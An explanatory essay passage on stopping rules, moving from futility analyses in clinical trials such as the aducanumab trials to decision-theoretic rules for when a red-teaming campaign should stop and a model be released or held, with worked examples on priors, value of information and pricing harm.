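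When Biogen added the data that patients had produced in the meantime, the advantage in EMERGE rose to 22 percent and the disadvantage in ENGAGE shrank to 2 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the company to recalculate conditional power at the interim analysis using each trial's own estimate. Conditional power remained at 0 percent for ENGAGE but rose from 12 to 59 percent for EMERGE. In June 2019 the FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare futility. In October, as Clinical Trials Arena reported, Biogen said it would apply for approval after all. The FDA granted approval in June 2021 amid considerable controversy.

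Pooling the trials was a reasonable plan if the drug had the same effect in both. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a trial of an effective drug would fall below the 20 percent cut-off halfway through, if it had been designed with 90 percent power:

| Basis for the forecast | True effects | Chance that a trial of an effective drug falls below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's own data | Full effect | 9.2% |
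| Pooled data from two trials | Full effect in both | 4.6% |
| Pooled data from two trials | Full effect in one, none in the other | 17% |

Pooling data halves the risk of stopping a trial of an effective drug if the trials agree, but nearly doubles it if their results differ. Some of the stopped trials would have failed anyway, since a trial with 90 percent power misses an effective drug one time in ten. A higher cut-off also raises the risk. For a single trial judged on its own data, the conditional power formula gives a risk of about 6 percent with a cut-off of 10 percent, and about 18 percent with a cut-off of 50 percent.

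The two trials' results clearly differed at the interim analysis. Biogen had also changed the protocol to let more patients reach the higher dose, and the change affected more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE. Later results might therefore have been better than earlier ones, a possibility the forecast did not account for.

Some Alzheimer's researchers concluded that futility analyses are too risky in their field. Gallo and Roychoudhury disagree and blame how the rule was applied in this case. They seem right, because the warning signs were visible before the trials stopped. The committee could have let EMERGE run a little longer and looked again. But it isn't clear that the drug was effective. The poor result in ENGAGE was a good reason to suspect that EMERGE's better result was luck, and after both trials ended early, nobody could collect the data that might have settled the question.

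### Binding and non-binding rules

The 20 percent threshold was a non-binding futility rule, meaning that it allowed Biogen to stop the trial but didn't require it to. Under a binding rule, researchers must stop once the trial meets the criterion.

The FDA's final guidance, *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019), allows both binding and non-binding futility rules. A non-binding rule does not increase the chance of approving a useless drug, because a trial that continues still has to meet the full standard at the end. A binding rule stops some useless drugs that would otherwise have succeeded by luck, so the researchers can use a slightly easier final standard. The easier standard is justified only if they follow the rule. If a trial continues after meeting a binding futility criterion, the FDA will probably treat it as having failed to show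 that the drug works, whatever the final result.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, generally recommends non-binding rules in its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), because a monitoring committee usually has to consider safety and other factors besides the main outcome. The draft also accepts non-binding rules based on predictive probability in trials that end with a conventional test, though the ICH notes that its members have not fully agreed on the section about Bayesian methods.

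The FDA's 2019 guidance says the choice between conditional power, posterior probability and predictive probability matters little as long as researchers evaluate how the whole design performs. Lee and Liu's lung cancer comparison supports this. The posterior rule stopped 45 percent of trials of a useless drug early, compared with 86 percent for the predictive rule, but trials under the posterior rule enrolled only about one more patient on average.

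A newer FDA draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), covers Bayesian designs in more detail. Researchers may set their standard for success to control the conventional false-positive rate. If the prior accurately reflects earlier evidence, they may instead interpret the posterior probability directly. They may also choose a standard that minimizes expected loss, counting the harm of both approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. The draft suggests that a somewhat optimistic prior can guard against stopping too early for futility. The FDA expects researchers to specify and justify the prior before the trial begins.

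### Two meanings of futility in red teaming

A drug trial is futile when the drug is unlikely to pass, and a red-teaming campaign can be futile in the same way. If a model is allowed at most one failure in 400 attempts, it cannot pass after two failures, and after one early failure it may have only a small chance of passing. Certification is then futile, and the team should hold the model. The next section works through a release decision that includes a computed stop for futility.

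The search for failures can also become futile when further attempts are unlikely to find anything that would change the decision. *Save money on A/B testing by asking the right question* describes the same situation in a web test. Suppose page B must be 40 percent better than page A to justify the cost of switching, and the data suggest that B is between 10 percent worse and 20 percent better. The tester still doesn't know which page is better, but can stop and keep A. The equivalent for a red team that has made many attempts without finding a failure is to stop searching and release the model.

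The two mistakes have very different consequences. Wrongly giving up on certification delays the release of a model that was safe enough, but the team can usually resume testing or repair the model and try again. If the team wrongly gives up on the search, it releases a model with failures it might have found, and users may suffer irreversible harm.

A red team should not use cut-offs of 10 or 20 percent to decide when to end its search, because they come from trials in which stopping means not approving the drug. In the earlier release example, a 1 in 302 chance of finding a failure was enough to justify another attempt.

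A red team that ends its search and releases the model is more like researchers who stop a trial early because the drug works. Regulators are much stricter about stopping for success than about stopping for futility. The FDA's 2019 guidance says that researchers should stop for success only if the trial has met criteria set in advance, which usually require highly persuasive results. It also warns that stopping early for success leaves less evidence about safety.

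Stopping for futility, whether in a clinical trial or a red-teaming campaign, assumes that later results will resemble earlier ones. A better attack method can make that assumption wrong, as the change in dosing may have done in the aducanumab trials.

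## A release decision worked through with a known price

In this hypothetical campaign, a developer must either release or hold a new model, and everyone involved agrees on the prices. The loss function is the same as in the first example, with the exposure K at $1 billion and the cost of holding, now called H, at $1 million. Each attempt costs c = $10. The prior on p is uniform, the attempts are independent, and the judge makes no mistakes. For simplicity, the first failure ends the campaign and the developer holds the model.

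Ten dollars is a plausible price for a scripted attack on a chatbot, but low for an attack on an agent doing a long task. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), single tasks in some agentic benchmarks cost hundreds of dollars in tokens.

### From hold to release

Releasing and holding have the same expected cost when p is H/K, or 0.1 percent. After n clean attempts, the posterior mean of p is 1/(n + 2), so the expected loss from releasing is $1 billion/(n + 2). After 998 clean attempts, this equals the $1 million cost of holding. After 999, it falls to $999,001, so releasing becomes the better choice.

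This is a bad moment to stop testing, because releasing and holding are almost equally good and a single failure would make holding clearly better. If the next attempt fails, the posterior mean rises to 2/1,002 and the expected cost of releasing rises to 1,996,008 dollars. The developer would instead hold, at a cost of 1 million dollars, and save 996,008 dollars. The probability of that failure is 1/1,001, so the attempt is worth about 995 dollars, or about a hundred times its price.

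Comparing the average losses also gives a difference of 995 dollars. Releasing now has an average loss of 999,001 dollars. After one more attempt, the developer either releases, with an average loss of 998,004 dollars (probability 1,000/1,001), or holds, with a loss of 1 million dollars (probability 1/1,001). The average over both outcomes is 998,006 dollars.

For any clean run of at least 999 attempts, the next attempt is worth

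(2K/(n + 3) − H)/(n + 2)

This value falls as the run grows, because a failure becomes less likely and would also be less damning if it came.

| Clean attempts so far | Expected loss of releasing (dollars) | Better action | Value of the next attempt (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000,000 | Hold | 0 |
| 100 | 9,803,922 | Hold | 0 |
| 999 | 999,001 | Release | 995 |
| 1,500 | 665,779 | Release | 220 |
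| 1,900 | 525,762 | Release | 27 |
| 1,958 | 510,204 | Release | 10.15 |
| 1,959 | 509,944 | Release | 9.88 |

The look-ahead rule therefore ends the campaign after 1,959 clean attempts, when the next attempt is worth less than 10 dollars for the first time since release became the better action. Stopping there is optimal under the example's assumptions, because another clean attempt would make the one after it worth even less, and a failure would end the campaign anyway.

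### Why the rule fails at the start

The first two rows of the table show the same weakness in the look-ahead rule that appeared after 100 clean attempts in the earlier example, but here it appears before any testing. One clean attempt would still leave the expected loss of releasing at 333 million dollars, so the rule stops the campaign before the first attempt.

Radner and Stiglitz described this difficulty in 1984, when they pointed out that information need not have diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that each action is best over a whole region of beliefs. Someone whose belief lies well inside a region gains nothing from evidence that moves it only slightly.

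Whitmeyer also shows that whether a small amount of information has value depends on how it arrives. If the developer could buy a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of revealing p exactly, the ticket would carry little information on average, but it would still have some value because a winning ticket could change the decision. Whitmeyer proves that if the buyer can choose the most useful form for each small amount of information, even the first small amount is worth something. A red team can't choose the form, because it gets its evidence one attempt at a time, and no single clean attempt will reverse a decision to hold.

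As before, the remedy is to value the whole plan. Suppose the team tests until it sees a failure or reaches 1,959 clean attempts. Under the uniform prior, it reaches 1,959 with probability 1/1,960. Releasing then has an expected loss of 509,944 dollars, which is 490,056 less than the 1 million dollar loss from holding. Multiplying that saving by the probability of reaching it gives an expected gain of 250 dollars.

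Testing costs much less than 1,959 × 10 dollars on average, because most campaigns under this prior end almost at once. The team always makes the first attempt, but makes the second only if the first was clean (probability 1/2), the third only if the first two were clean (probability 1/3), and so on. The expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,959, or 8.16, so the expected testing cost is about 82 dollars. The plan has a net value of about 168 dollars, so the campaign is worth starting.

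*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a general version of this comparison, the one-time look-ahead rule, which the chapter credits to Biesterfeld. The tester compares stopping now with continuing to each fixed later time, and continues if any of them gives a better expected result. This rule can still miss a plan that is better than stopping. In the chapter's example, a statistician estimates the average of a series of random counts at a small cost per observation. Looking one observation ahead, looking two ahead, and comparing with any single later time all favour stopping immediately. Yet it is better to take one observation and then decide whether to go on to the 41st.

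Frazier and Powell describe a related paradox in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, which studies how to divide a budget of measurements among alternatives to pick the best. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some completely is often better than measuring all of them equally. A developer with two models and 1,000 attempts would face something similar at the prices used here. With 500 attempts on each, neither model could reach the 999 clean attempts it needs for release, but 1,000 attempts on one might be enough.

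### A campaign that is not worth starting

No test can be worth more than the value of perfect information, which is the developer's expected saving from learning p exactly before choosing. According to *Expected Value of Sample Information*, research is potentially worthwhile only if it costs less than this.

A developer who knew the value of p would release when it was below 0.1 percent and hold otherwise. Under the uniform prior, p has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that low. If it is, releasing saves between nothing and 1 million dollars, with an average of 500,000. Perfect information is therefore worth 500 dollars.

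If each attempt costs 100 dollars instead of 10, the campaign is futile from the start, and the developer should hold the model without testing it. Testing can help only if it might lead to release, which takes at least 999 clean attempts. The expected number of attempts in pursuit of release is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/999, or 7.48, so testing would cost about 750 dollars on average, more than even perfect information is worth. At these stakes, the campaign is worth starting only if an attempt costs less than about 31 dollars.

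A quicker check would not have settled whether to continue. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, propose checking a clinical trial against two bounds on the value of continuing at each interim analysis. The upper bound is the value of perfect information minus the cost of the next batch of patients, and the trial should stop if it is negative. The lower bound is the value of deciding after just the next batch, minus that batch's cost, and the trial should continue if it is positive. With batches of one attempt, the bounds are 400 and −100 dollars when an attempt costs 100 dollars, and 490 and −10 dollars when it costs 10. The check is inconclusive at both prices, although the campaign is worth running at 10 dollars.

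Dymock and colleagues admit that the decision is complicated when zero lies between the bounds. The obvious remedy is to look further ahead, but this can take much more computing time. In their worked example, a trial of two ways to protect infants from a respiratory virus, allowing for one additional analysis increased the time from about five seconds to about three days. The release example is easier because only the length of the clean run matters.

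Futility also depends on what the team already knows. Suppose it has about 150 clean attempts from earlier work on the same model, made by the same procedure. Continuing is then just worthwhile at the same price of 100 dollars an attempt. The model has already passed the stage at which it was expected to fail under the uniform prior, so the chance of reaching a release has risen from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11.

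### The chance of finishing

The predictive probability from the clinical trials applies here too, where success means the team reaches 1,959 clean attempts. After n clean attempts, the probability of success is (n + 1)/1,960, which is about 5 percent after 100 and about 51 percent after 1,000.

With the 10 percent futility cut-off from Lee and Liu's example, the team would stop after 100 clean attempts. At 10 dollars an attempt, the remaining tests would cost about 3,000 dollars on average, since a failure would probably end them early. The team has a 5 percent chance of reaching the end, which would save 490,056 dollars, so that chance is worth about 25,000 dollars. Stopping would therefore give up about 22,000 dollars in expected savings after testing costs, even though the campaign will probably end in hold. These prices justify a cut-off of 3,000/490,056, or about 0.6 percent.

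After 1,000 clean attempts, the developer could already release, so the 49 percent chance of not finishing is now the chance that further testing finds a failure before the public does. Releasing at once has an expected loss of 998,004 dollars. Continuing to 1,959 attempts reduces that to about 756,000 dollars, including the cost of the tests.

Searching for failures becomes futile after 1,959 clean attempts. The next attempt has a 1 in 1,961 chance of finding a failure, which would change the decision from release to hold and save 19,368 dollars. The product is the 9.88 dollars in the table. The model may still be too dangerous to release, since there is a 14 percent chance that p is above the break-even rate of 0.1 percent. Perfect information would be worth about 72,000 dollars, but the team stops because one more attempt would provide too little of that information.

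### What happens if the first failure does not end the campaign

The simplification accounts for most of the suspiciously wide gap between 72,000 dollars and 9.88 dollars. A team that had to hold after one failure could never distinguish a model that fails once in 500 attempts from one that fails once in 5,000.

Suppose instead that the team may keep testing after a failure and decide on the full count. After 1,959 attempts without a failure, it considers a fixed batch of 2,000 more. It would release if the batch produced two or fewer failures and hold if it produced three or more. The probability of three or more is about 13 percent, and the expected savings from holding in those cases make the batch worth about $34,000, while it costs $20,000. The team should therefore continue, even though the next attempt alone is worth less than it costs. The look-ahead rule fails here, as it did at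 the start, because it considers only one attempt, which barely affects the decision, when 2,000 might reverse it.

Holding after the first failure can also be a mistake. If a failure follows 1,000 clean attempts, the team could plan for 2,000 more and release if all of them are clean. The chance of that is about 11 percent, and releasing would then save 334,000 dollars compared with holding. After testing costs, the plan is worth about 30,000 dollars more than holding immediately.

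So 1,959 is the right stopping point only for a team that would hold the release after any failure. Most developers would probably try to repair the model first, which raises the separate problem of how far the earlier test results apply to the repaired model.

### A different prior

The red-teaming campaign is worth only $168, even though the release decision has $1 billion of exposure, because the uniform prior gives the model a 1 in 1,000 chance of being releasable.

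Suppose the developer assigns probability 1/2 to p = 0, where the attack never works, and spreads the other half uniformly over p from 0 to 1. A run of n attempts with no successes is certain if p = 0 and has probability 1/(n + 1) under the uniform half. By Bayes's rule, the uniform half has probability 1/(n + 2) after a clean run. The mean of p within that half is also 1/(n + 2), so the overall mean is 1/(n + 2)². Releasing has a lower expected loss than holding once (n + 2)² exceeds 1,000, which takes 30 clean attempts instead of the 999 needed with a fully uniform prior.

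Even here the team should not stop as soon as release becomes the better action. After 30 clean attempts, the next one is worth about $58,000 because a failure would rule out p = 0. The look-ahead rule continues to 526 clean attempts.

The same calculation for smaller beliefs in p = 0 shows how quickly the answer moves:

| Prior belief that p = 0 | Clean attempts before release beats hold | Clean attempts at which testing stops | Net value of the campaign at the start (dollars) |
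|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 999 | 1,959 | 168 |
| 1% | 268 | 1,576 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 89 | 970 | 99,000 |
| 50% | 30 | 526 | 496,000 |

A developer who thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the attack never works needs about a quarter as many clean attempts before releasing is better than holding. The stopping point moves less than the break-even point because it also depends on the price of an attempt. The net value of the campaign changes most, by a factor of about 3,000 between the first row and the last.

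The prior that puts half its probability on a failure rate of zero is also very sensitive to a single failure. After 526 clean attempts, the expected loss from releasing is about 3,600 dollars, but a failure on the next attempt would raise it to about 3.8 million dollars.

### What could justify either prior

A uniform prior gives no weight to the developer's own opinion of the model. A release reviewer might insist on it for that reason, especially for a new kind of attack with no track record, but it isn't the most cautious choice. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants about 99 percent confidence that safety-critical software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure.

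They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. Many priors share those three probabilities. Under the least favourable of them, the software needs 46,861 demands without a failure, ten times as many as under the full uniform prior. Other claims and ranges gave requirements of roughly 39,000 to 52,000. An assessor who can defend the three probabilities but not the full uniform prior has no good reason to use the lower figure.

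A belief in p = 0 needs positive evidence. Salako and Muhammad accept that some software may be free of faults, and the evidence they list for reliability includes detailed analysis of the code, the quality of the development process and long successful use elsewhere. The belief is harder to justify for a language model, which usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so almost any output has some chance of appearing. An exact zero is easier to defend when something outside the model blocks the failure, as when an agent has no network connection to leak a file through.

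The developer has to justify a substantial belief that p is far below one in 1,000, but p doesn't have to be exactly zero. If p were one in a billion, the expected loss from releasing would be 1 dollar, and the calculation would hardly change.

Past campaigns might supply that belief. Schultzberg and Frånberg would fit a prior of this shape to a company's past web tests, with a lump of probability at zero for changes that have no effect and a bell curve for the rest. They warn that a record can give a misleading prior however large it is, for example if it includes only successful changes or mixes unlike programmes. A red team's record has a worse defect, because a past campaign that found nothing shows only that p was too low for that campaign to detect, not that p was zero. The team would need to know that the model also held up after release before counting it towards the lump.

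The answer also depends on how the other half of the prior is spread. A uniform spread puts most of it on high success rates, which a few dozen clean attempts rule out. The worst-case method of Salako and Muhammad puts it wherever it does the most harm. If the developer keeps the half belief in p = 0 but assumes nothing about the rest, that is a success rate of about one in 220, which is high enough to be costly and low enough to survive a fairly long test. Release is then sure to beat hold only after about 280 clean attempts. For a developer who can defend the belief in zero but has no view about how an imperfect model would behave, 280 is a much safer figure than 30.

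### What depends on independence

The break-even rate of 0.1 percent depends only on the prices, and the 500-dollar value of perfect information depends only on the prices and the prior, so both hold even if the attempts aren't independent. Every result that involves counting clean attempts does depend on independence, including the break-even points, the stopping points, the predictive probabilities and the expected cost of testing.

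Suppose the attempts come in groups of ten rewordings, and all ten in a group succeed or fail together. The team then learns as much from each group as from one independent attempt, so it needs 9,990 clean attempts before releasing has a lower expected loss than holding. If it runs every group in full, each independent result costs 100 dollars, the price at which the campaign under the uniform prior was not worth starting.

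A team is rarely sure how closely its attempts are related, and this doubt alone can rule out release. Suppose the developer keeps the uniform prior on p but allows a 5 percent chance that all the attempts are effectively the same, so that a clean run of any length counts as one clean result. The posterior mean of p falls to about 14 percent after a dozen clean attempts, then rises towards one third, and release never beats hold. The mean rises because, under the uniform prior, a long clean run is far more probable if the attempts are all the same than if they are independent, so a longer run makes it more likely that they were all the same. Release can beat hold only if the initial chance that the attempts are all the same is below about 1.5 in a million.

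Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same pattern with a more general model, in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. They assumed that an assessor of a nuclear plant's protection system had a 5 percent doubt about independence in each direction, and took the least favourable prior consistent with it. The assessor's confidence first rose with the number of clean tests, much as it would under independence, then fell towards zero. The doubt about failures clustering caused the entire fall, and the opposite doubt made no visible difference. In red-teaming, tests that are too easy or a judge that misses failures could produce a misleading run of clean tests.

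This is a worst-case analysis, and a developer could reasonably object that nobody should become more worried with every clean result. The objection is strong when the model may well be safe, since that would also explain a long clean run. If the developer puts half the prior on p = 0, it can tolerate a chance of up to about 0.6 percent that all the attempts are the same and still release after a long enough run. That limit is about 4,000 times higher than under the uniform prior. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction for software that may contain no faults. But a team whose attempts all came from a few people or one attack program would still find the 0.6 percent limit hard to meet.

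## The same campaign when a missed failure has no agreed price

The last example assumed an agreed exposure K of $1 billion. In practice, two sensible people could easily disagree about K by a factor of ten or a hundred. Releasing beats holding once the posterior mean of p falls below H/K, where H is the cost of holding, so the length of the clean run needed before release depends on that ratio. In this example, H stays at $1 million and each attempt still costs $10, while K varies.

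### How the clean run grows with K

With the uniform prior, the posterior mean after n clean attempts is 1/(n + 2), so release becomes the better action when

n > K/H − 2

and the clean run grows in proportion to K. If half the belief is on p = 0 and the other half is uniform, the mean is 1/(n + 2)², and the condition becomes

n > √(K/H) − 2

A tenfold rise in K then takes the run only from 30 attempts to 99.

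Now suppose the developer is sure that the model is either sound, with p = 0, or broken in one known way, with p = 1 percent, and thinks both equally likely. A clean run is certain if the model is sound and has probability 0.99ⁿ if it is broken, so the posterior mean is 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ/(1 + 0.99ⁿ). This falls below H/K when

n > ln(0.01 × K/H − 1) / ln(1/0.99)

The run now grows with the logarithm of K, and each tenfold rise adds roughly 230 attempts.

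| Exposure K | Uniform prior | Half on p = 0, rest uniform | Either 0 or 1%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 999 | 30 | 219 |
| $10 billion | 9,999 | 99 | 458 |
| $100 billion | 99,999 | 315 | 688 |
| $1 trillion | 999,999 | 999 | 917 |

A clean run of n attempts makes failure rates well above 1/n implausible but barely changes the plausibility of rates well below it. Under the uniform prior, the rates that remain plausible lie between zero and roughly 1/n, so the mean rate shrinks like 1/n. If half the prior probability is on zero, the uniform half keeps only about 1/n of the probability after the run, and its mean rate is also about 1/n, so the overall mean shrinks like 1/n². If the only candidate rates are zero and 1 percent, the prior has no rates in between that could remain plausible, and each clean attempt cuts the odds of a broken model by 1 percent.

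A developer who discovers that K was ten times too low therefore needs 9,000 more clean attempts under the uniform prior, 239 under the two-candidate prior, and 69 under the prior that puts half its probability on zero.

This tolerance of a wrong price comes entirely from the prior, and it is fragile. The cautious developer from the last example, who puts half the belief on p = 0 but assumes nothing about the rest, needs a clean run of about 0.28 × K/H. That length is again proportional to K, so a tenfold increase in K raises it from 280 attempts to 2,800. The logarithmic growth also depends on the "sound" model never failing. If that model fails once in 100,000 attempts, no clean run is long enough once K reaches $100 billion.

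A higher K can also make testing pointless. Under the uniform prior, learning p exactly is worth H²/(2K). If K is $10 billion, that value falls from $500 in the last example to $50, while the attempts needed to reach release would cost about $100 on average. The campaign is worth starting only if K is below about $2.7 billion. Above that, the developer should hold without testing.

### How risk modellers price the harm

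There is no standard way to find K. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on the state of the art. The European Union's Code of Practice nonetheless asks developers to use "state of the art" methods.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the more detailed attempts. The modeller picks a few scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For each scenario, the modeller estimates four quantities for attackers without AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The modeller then chooses benchmarks that measure relevant AI skills and asks experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark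 tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values, then discuss their answers and estimate again. Finally, a simulation draws values from the experts' distributions and multiplies them to produce a distribution of annual harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public web software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. They assumed that without AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, for a total of $102 million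 a year.

Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. Estimating the number of attempts from the gang's working hours gave 150, using past convictions and victim counts gave 350, and assuming that a gang needs roughly one ransom a month to stay motivated gave 400. The final estimate was 200.

For gangs using the best AI of late 2025, the simulated annual harm had a most likely value of $103 million. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. For an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, which is probably closer to current models, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

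### What the checks cover

In one test of the method, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, and a reviewer who can spot a planted error may still make the same unintentional mistakes as the modellers.

Expert time is a bigger problem. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. The published figures for all nine scenarios, including the ransomware range above, come from a language model simulating five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its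 estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the model estimated, sometimes more than ten times as large. Under the uniform prior, a tenfold difference would mean ten times as many clean attempts.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between humans and a language model would not prove either right. They would like to register predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers, which would test whether the predictions are accurate. For now, the cyber report recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

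### From a published range to a number of attempts

The ransomware figures are still useful for showing what a range of this width does to the campaign. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, a factor they left out. The harm figure can therefore stand in for K and the missing factor for p. With H still at $1 million, the clean runs needed before release beats hold are:

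| Annual harm used as K | Uniform prior | Half on p = 0, rest uniform | Either 0 or 1%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.8 million | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| $103 million | 102 | 9 | 0 |
| $1.75 billion | 1,747 | 40 | 279 |

If K and p are independent, the expected loss of releasing is the mean of K times the mean of p, so the right figure to use is the mean of K, which none of the three rows gives. The mean of a lopsided distribution depends mostly on its upper end. A lognormal curve through the two outer figures has a mean of about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. With that mean, the rule requires about 450 clean attempts under the uniform prior.

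The harm figure also includes attacks the gangs would have made without AI, so it overstates the harm one release adds. But it covers only one scenario over one year.

A mismatch of units could matter more than either. The red team's p is the chance that one attempt works, but a gang can keep trying until it gets through. If each gang makes m tries and one success gives it everything it needs, the harm is K × (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ), and under the uniform prior release beats hold only when

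n > m × (K/H − 1) − 1

With K at $103 million and 100 tries per gang, the clean run rises from 102 attempts to about 10,200. A developer who takes K from a risk model and p from a red team without checking the number of tries per gang could get the length of the clean run wrong by a factor of 100, even if both numbers are correct.

### Reporting the break-even price

Instead of choosing K, the team can report the value at which the decision changes, which is H divided by the posterior mean of p. After 300 clean attempts, this break-even K is $302 million under the uniform prior. If the prior puts half its probability on p = 0, the break-even K is about $1.1 billion if the team assumes nothing about the other half and $91 billion if the other half is uniform.

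The decision-makers then only have to judge whether K is above or below the break-even figure. For the ransomware range, a figure of $302 million doesn't settle the decision, because it lies inside the range. But after 1,959 clean attempts, the break-even K under the uniform prior is $1.96 billion, which is above the 95th percentile. If we ignore repeated tries, people who disagree about where K lies within the range could still agree to release.

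This is the most useful of the alternatives, but it moves much of the dispute from the price to the prior. The team should therefore report the figure for several priors, and also how much one failure would change it. With half the prior probability on p = 0 and the rest uniform, a failure after 526 clean attempts would cut the break-even K from about $279 billion to $265 million.

Break-even reporting doesn't tell the team when to stop either, because every clean attempt raises the break-even figure. The team could stop when the figure passes the highest K that anyone involved would defend, but it would still need to check that reaching that point is worth the cost.

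### A ceiling on the probability of harm

Regulators often set a maximum probability instead of a price. Murray and colleagues note that in aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. With the uniform prior, a red team would need about a billion clean attempts to show an equally low rate per attempt, which would cost $10 billion.

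A ceiling implies a price even if nobody states one. If the posterior mean of p must be below one in 10,000, the developer acts as if K were 10,000 times H. For a model that costs $1 million to hold, K is then $10 billion. For one that costs $50 million to hold, the same ceiling implies $500 billion, although the harm from the two models may be identical. A regulator may want this if it thinks commercial losses should never justify extra risk, but it should make that choice knowingly.

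Ceilings often come with a confidence level, which can go badly wrong because it doesn't account for how far above the ceiling p might be. Suppose the team must be 95 percent sure that p is below one in 10,000. The uniform prior requires 29,955 clean attempts. A prior that puts half its probability on p = 0 requires only 18, because by then the team is 95 percent sure that p is zero. But in the remaining 5 percent of cases, the model fails about one time in 20 on average, so the overall mean of p is one in 400, which is 25 times the ceiling.

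AI companies have mostly avoided stating either a price or a ceiling. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. They point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards. Releasing a model similarly implies a limit on the price of a missed failure. A developer with a uniform prior who releases after 300 clean attempts, when holding the model back would cost $1 million, is acting as if K were below $302 million.

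### Minimax regret

Regret is the developer's loss, including the cost of testing, minus the loss from the best action for someone who already knew p. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest possible regret and needs no prior.

*How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) derives such a rule for experiments comparing two treatments. The experimenter stops when the difference in average outcomes, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold that depends on the sampling cost and the variability of the outcomes. This is also the best Bayesian rule under the least favourable prior, which allows only two possibilities. Under that prior, the experimenter needs 40 percent fewer observations on average than a fixed-size experiment with the same regret before sampling costs, and picks the worse treatment about 23 percent of the time. That error rate is tolerable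 only if the loss from a wrong choice is small compared with the cost of the extra sampling needed to avoid it.

An experimenter who minimized the largest possible loss would always keep the status quo without experimenting, so Adusumilli doesn't use that rule. The release decision has the same problem, because holding costs $1 million whatever p is and testing can only add to that. A developer who minimizes the largest possible loss will therefore hold every model untested.

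The threshold formula doesn't apply to counts of rare failures, but the criterion does. Suppose the team again tests until the first failure and releases the model after n clean attempts. Raising n makes the team less likely to release a bad model but more likely to hold a good one because of a single rare failure. With K at $1 billion, the worst regret is smallest, at about $184,000, when n is about 860. Holding without testing has a worst regret of $1 million, so the campaign is worthwhile by this criterion.

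Minimax regret removes the argument about the prior, but the developer still has to supply K, the disputed price of a missed failure. At $10 billion, the best n is a little over 8,000, so the clean run grows almost in proportion to K, as it does under the uniform prior.

The developer could also try to guard against every K in the ransomware range. But K is so uncertain that even the best n, about 520, has a worst regret of about $920,000, hardly better than holding without a test. A model that fails once in 130 attempts should be released if K is $8.8 million, but it would almost never get through 520 attempts without a failure. If K is at the high end of the range, 520 attempts are too few to rule out a costly failure rate.

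### Severity classes

A team that can't agree on the dollar value of a missed failure may still agree that help with a weapon is far worse than a rude reply. It can sort failures into classes and set a separate stopping rule for each. Murray and colleagues describe a ten-level matrix by Wisakanto and colleagues that combines severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with broad bands of likelihood.

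Putting failures into separate classes fixes a defect in the example, which uses one p and one K for every kind of failure. A model might give rude replies once in 50 attempts and weapons advice once in a million, and an average of the two rates would be useless.

Using classes doesn't remove the need for a price, though. If a class covers a tenfold range of K, a cautious team has to test for the top of the range. Under the uniform prior, that takes ten times as many clean attempts as the bottom would. With half the belief on p = 0 and the rest uniform, it takes only about three times as many, so broad classes are much easier to defend with that prior.

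The highest class, risks that are intolerable at any level, is the hardest to handle. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of such risks to treaties such as those banning chemical and biological weapons. A red team that finds a failure can follow this rule by holding the model. After a clean run, the team can't follow the rule literally, because no number of clean attempts shows that p is zero. Unless something outside the model makes the failure impossible, the team has to accept some small probability of it, which brings back the ceiling and its implied price.

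### Catastrophic losses

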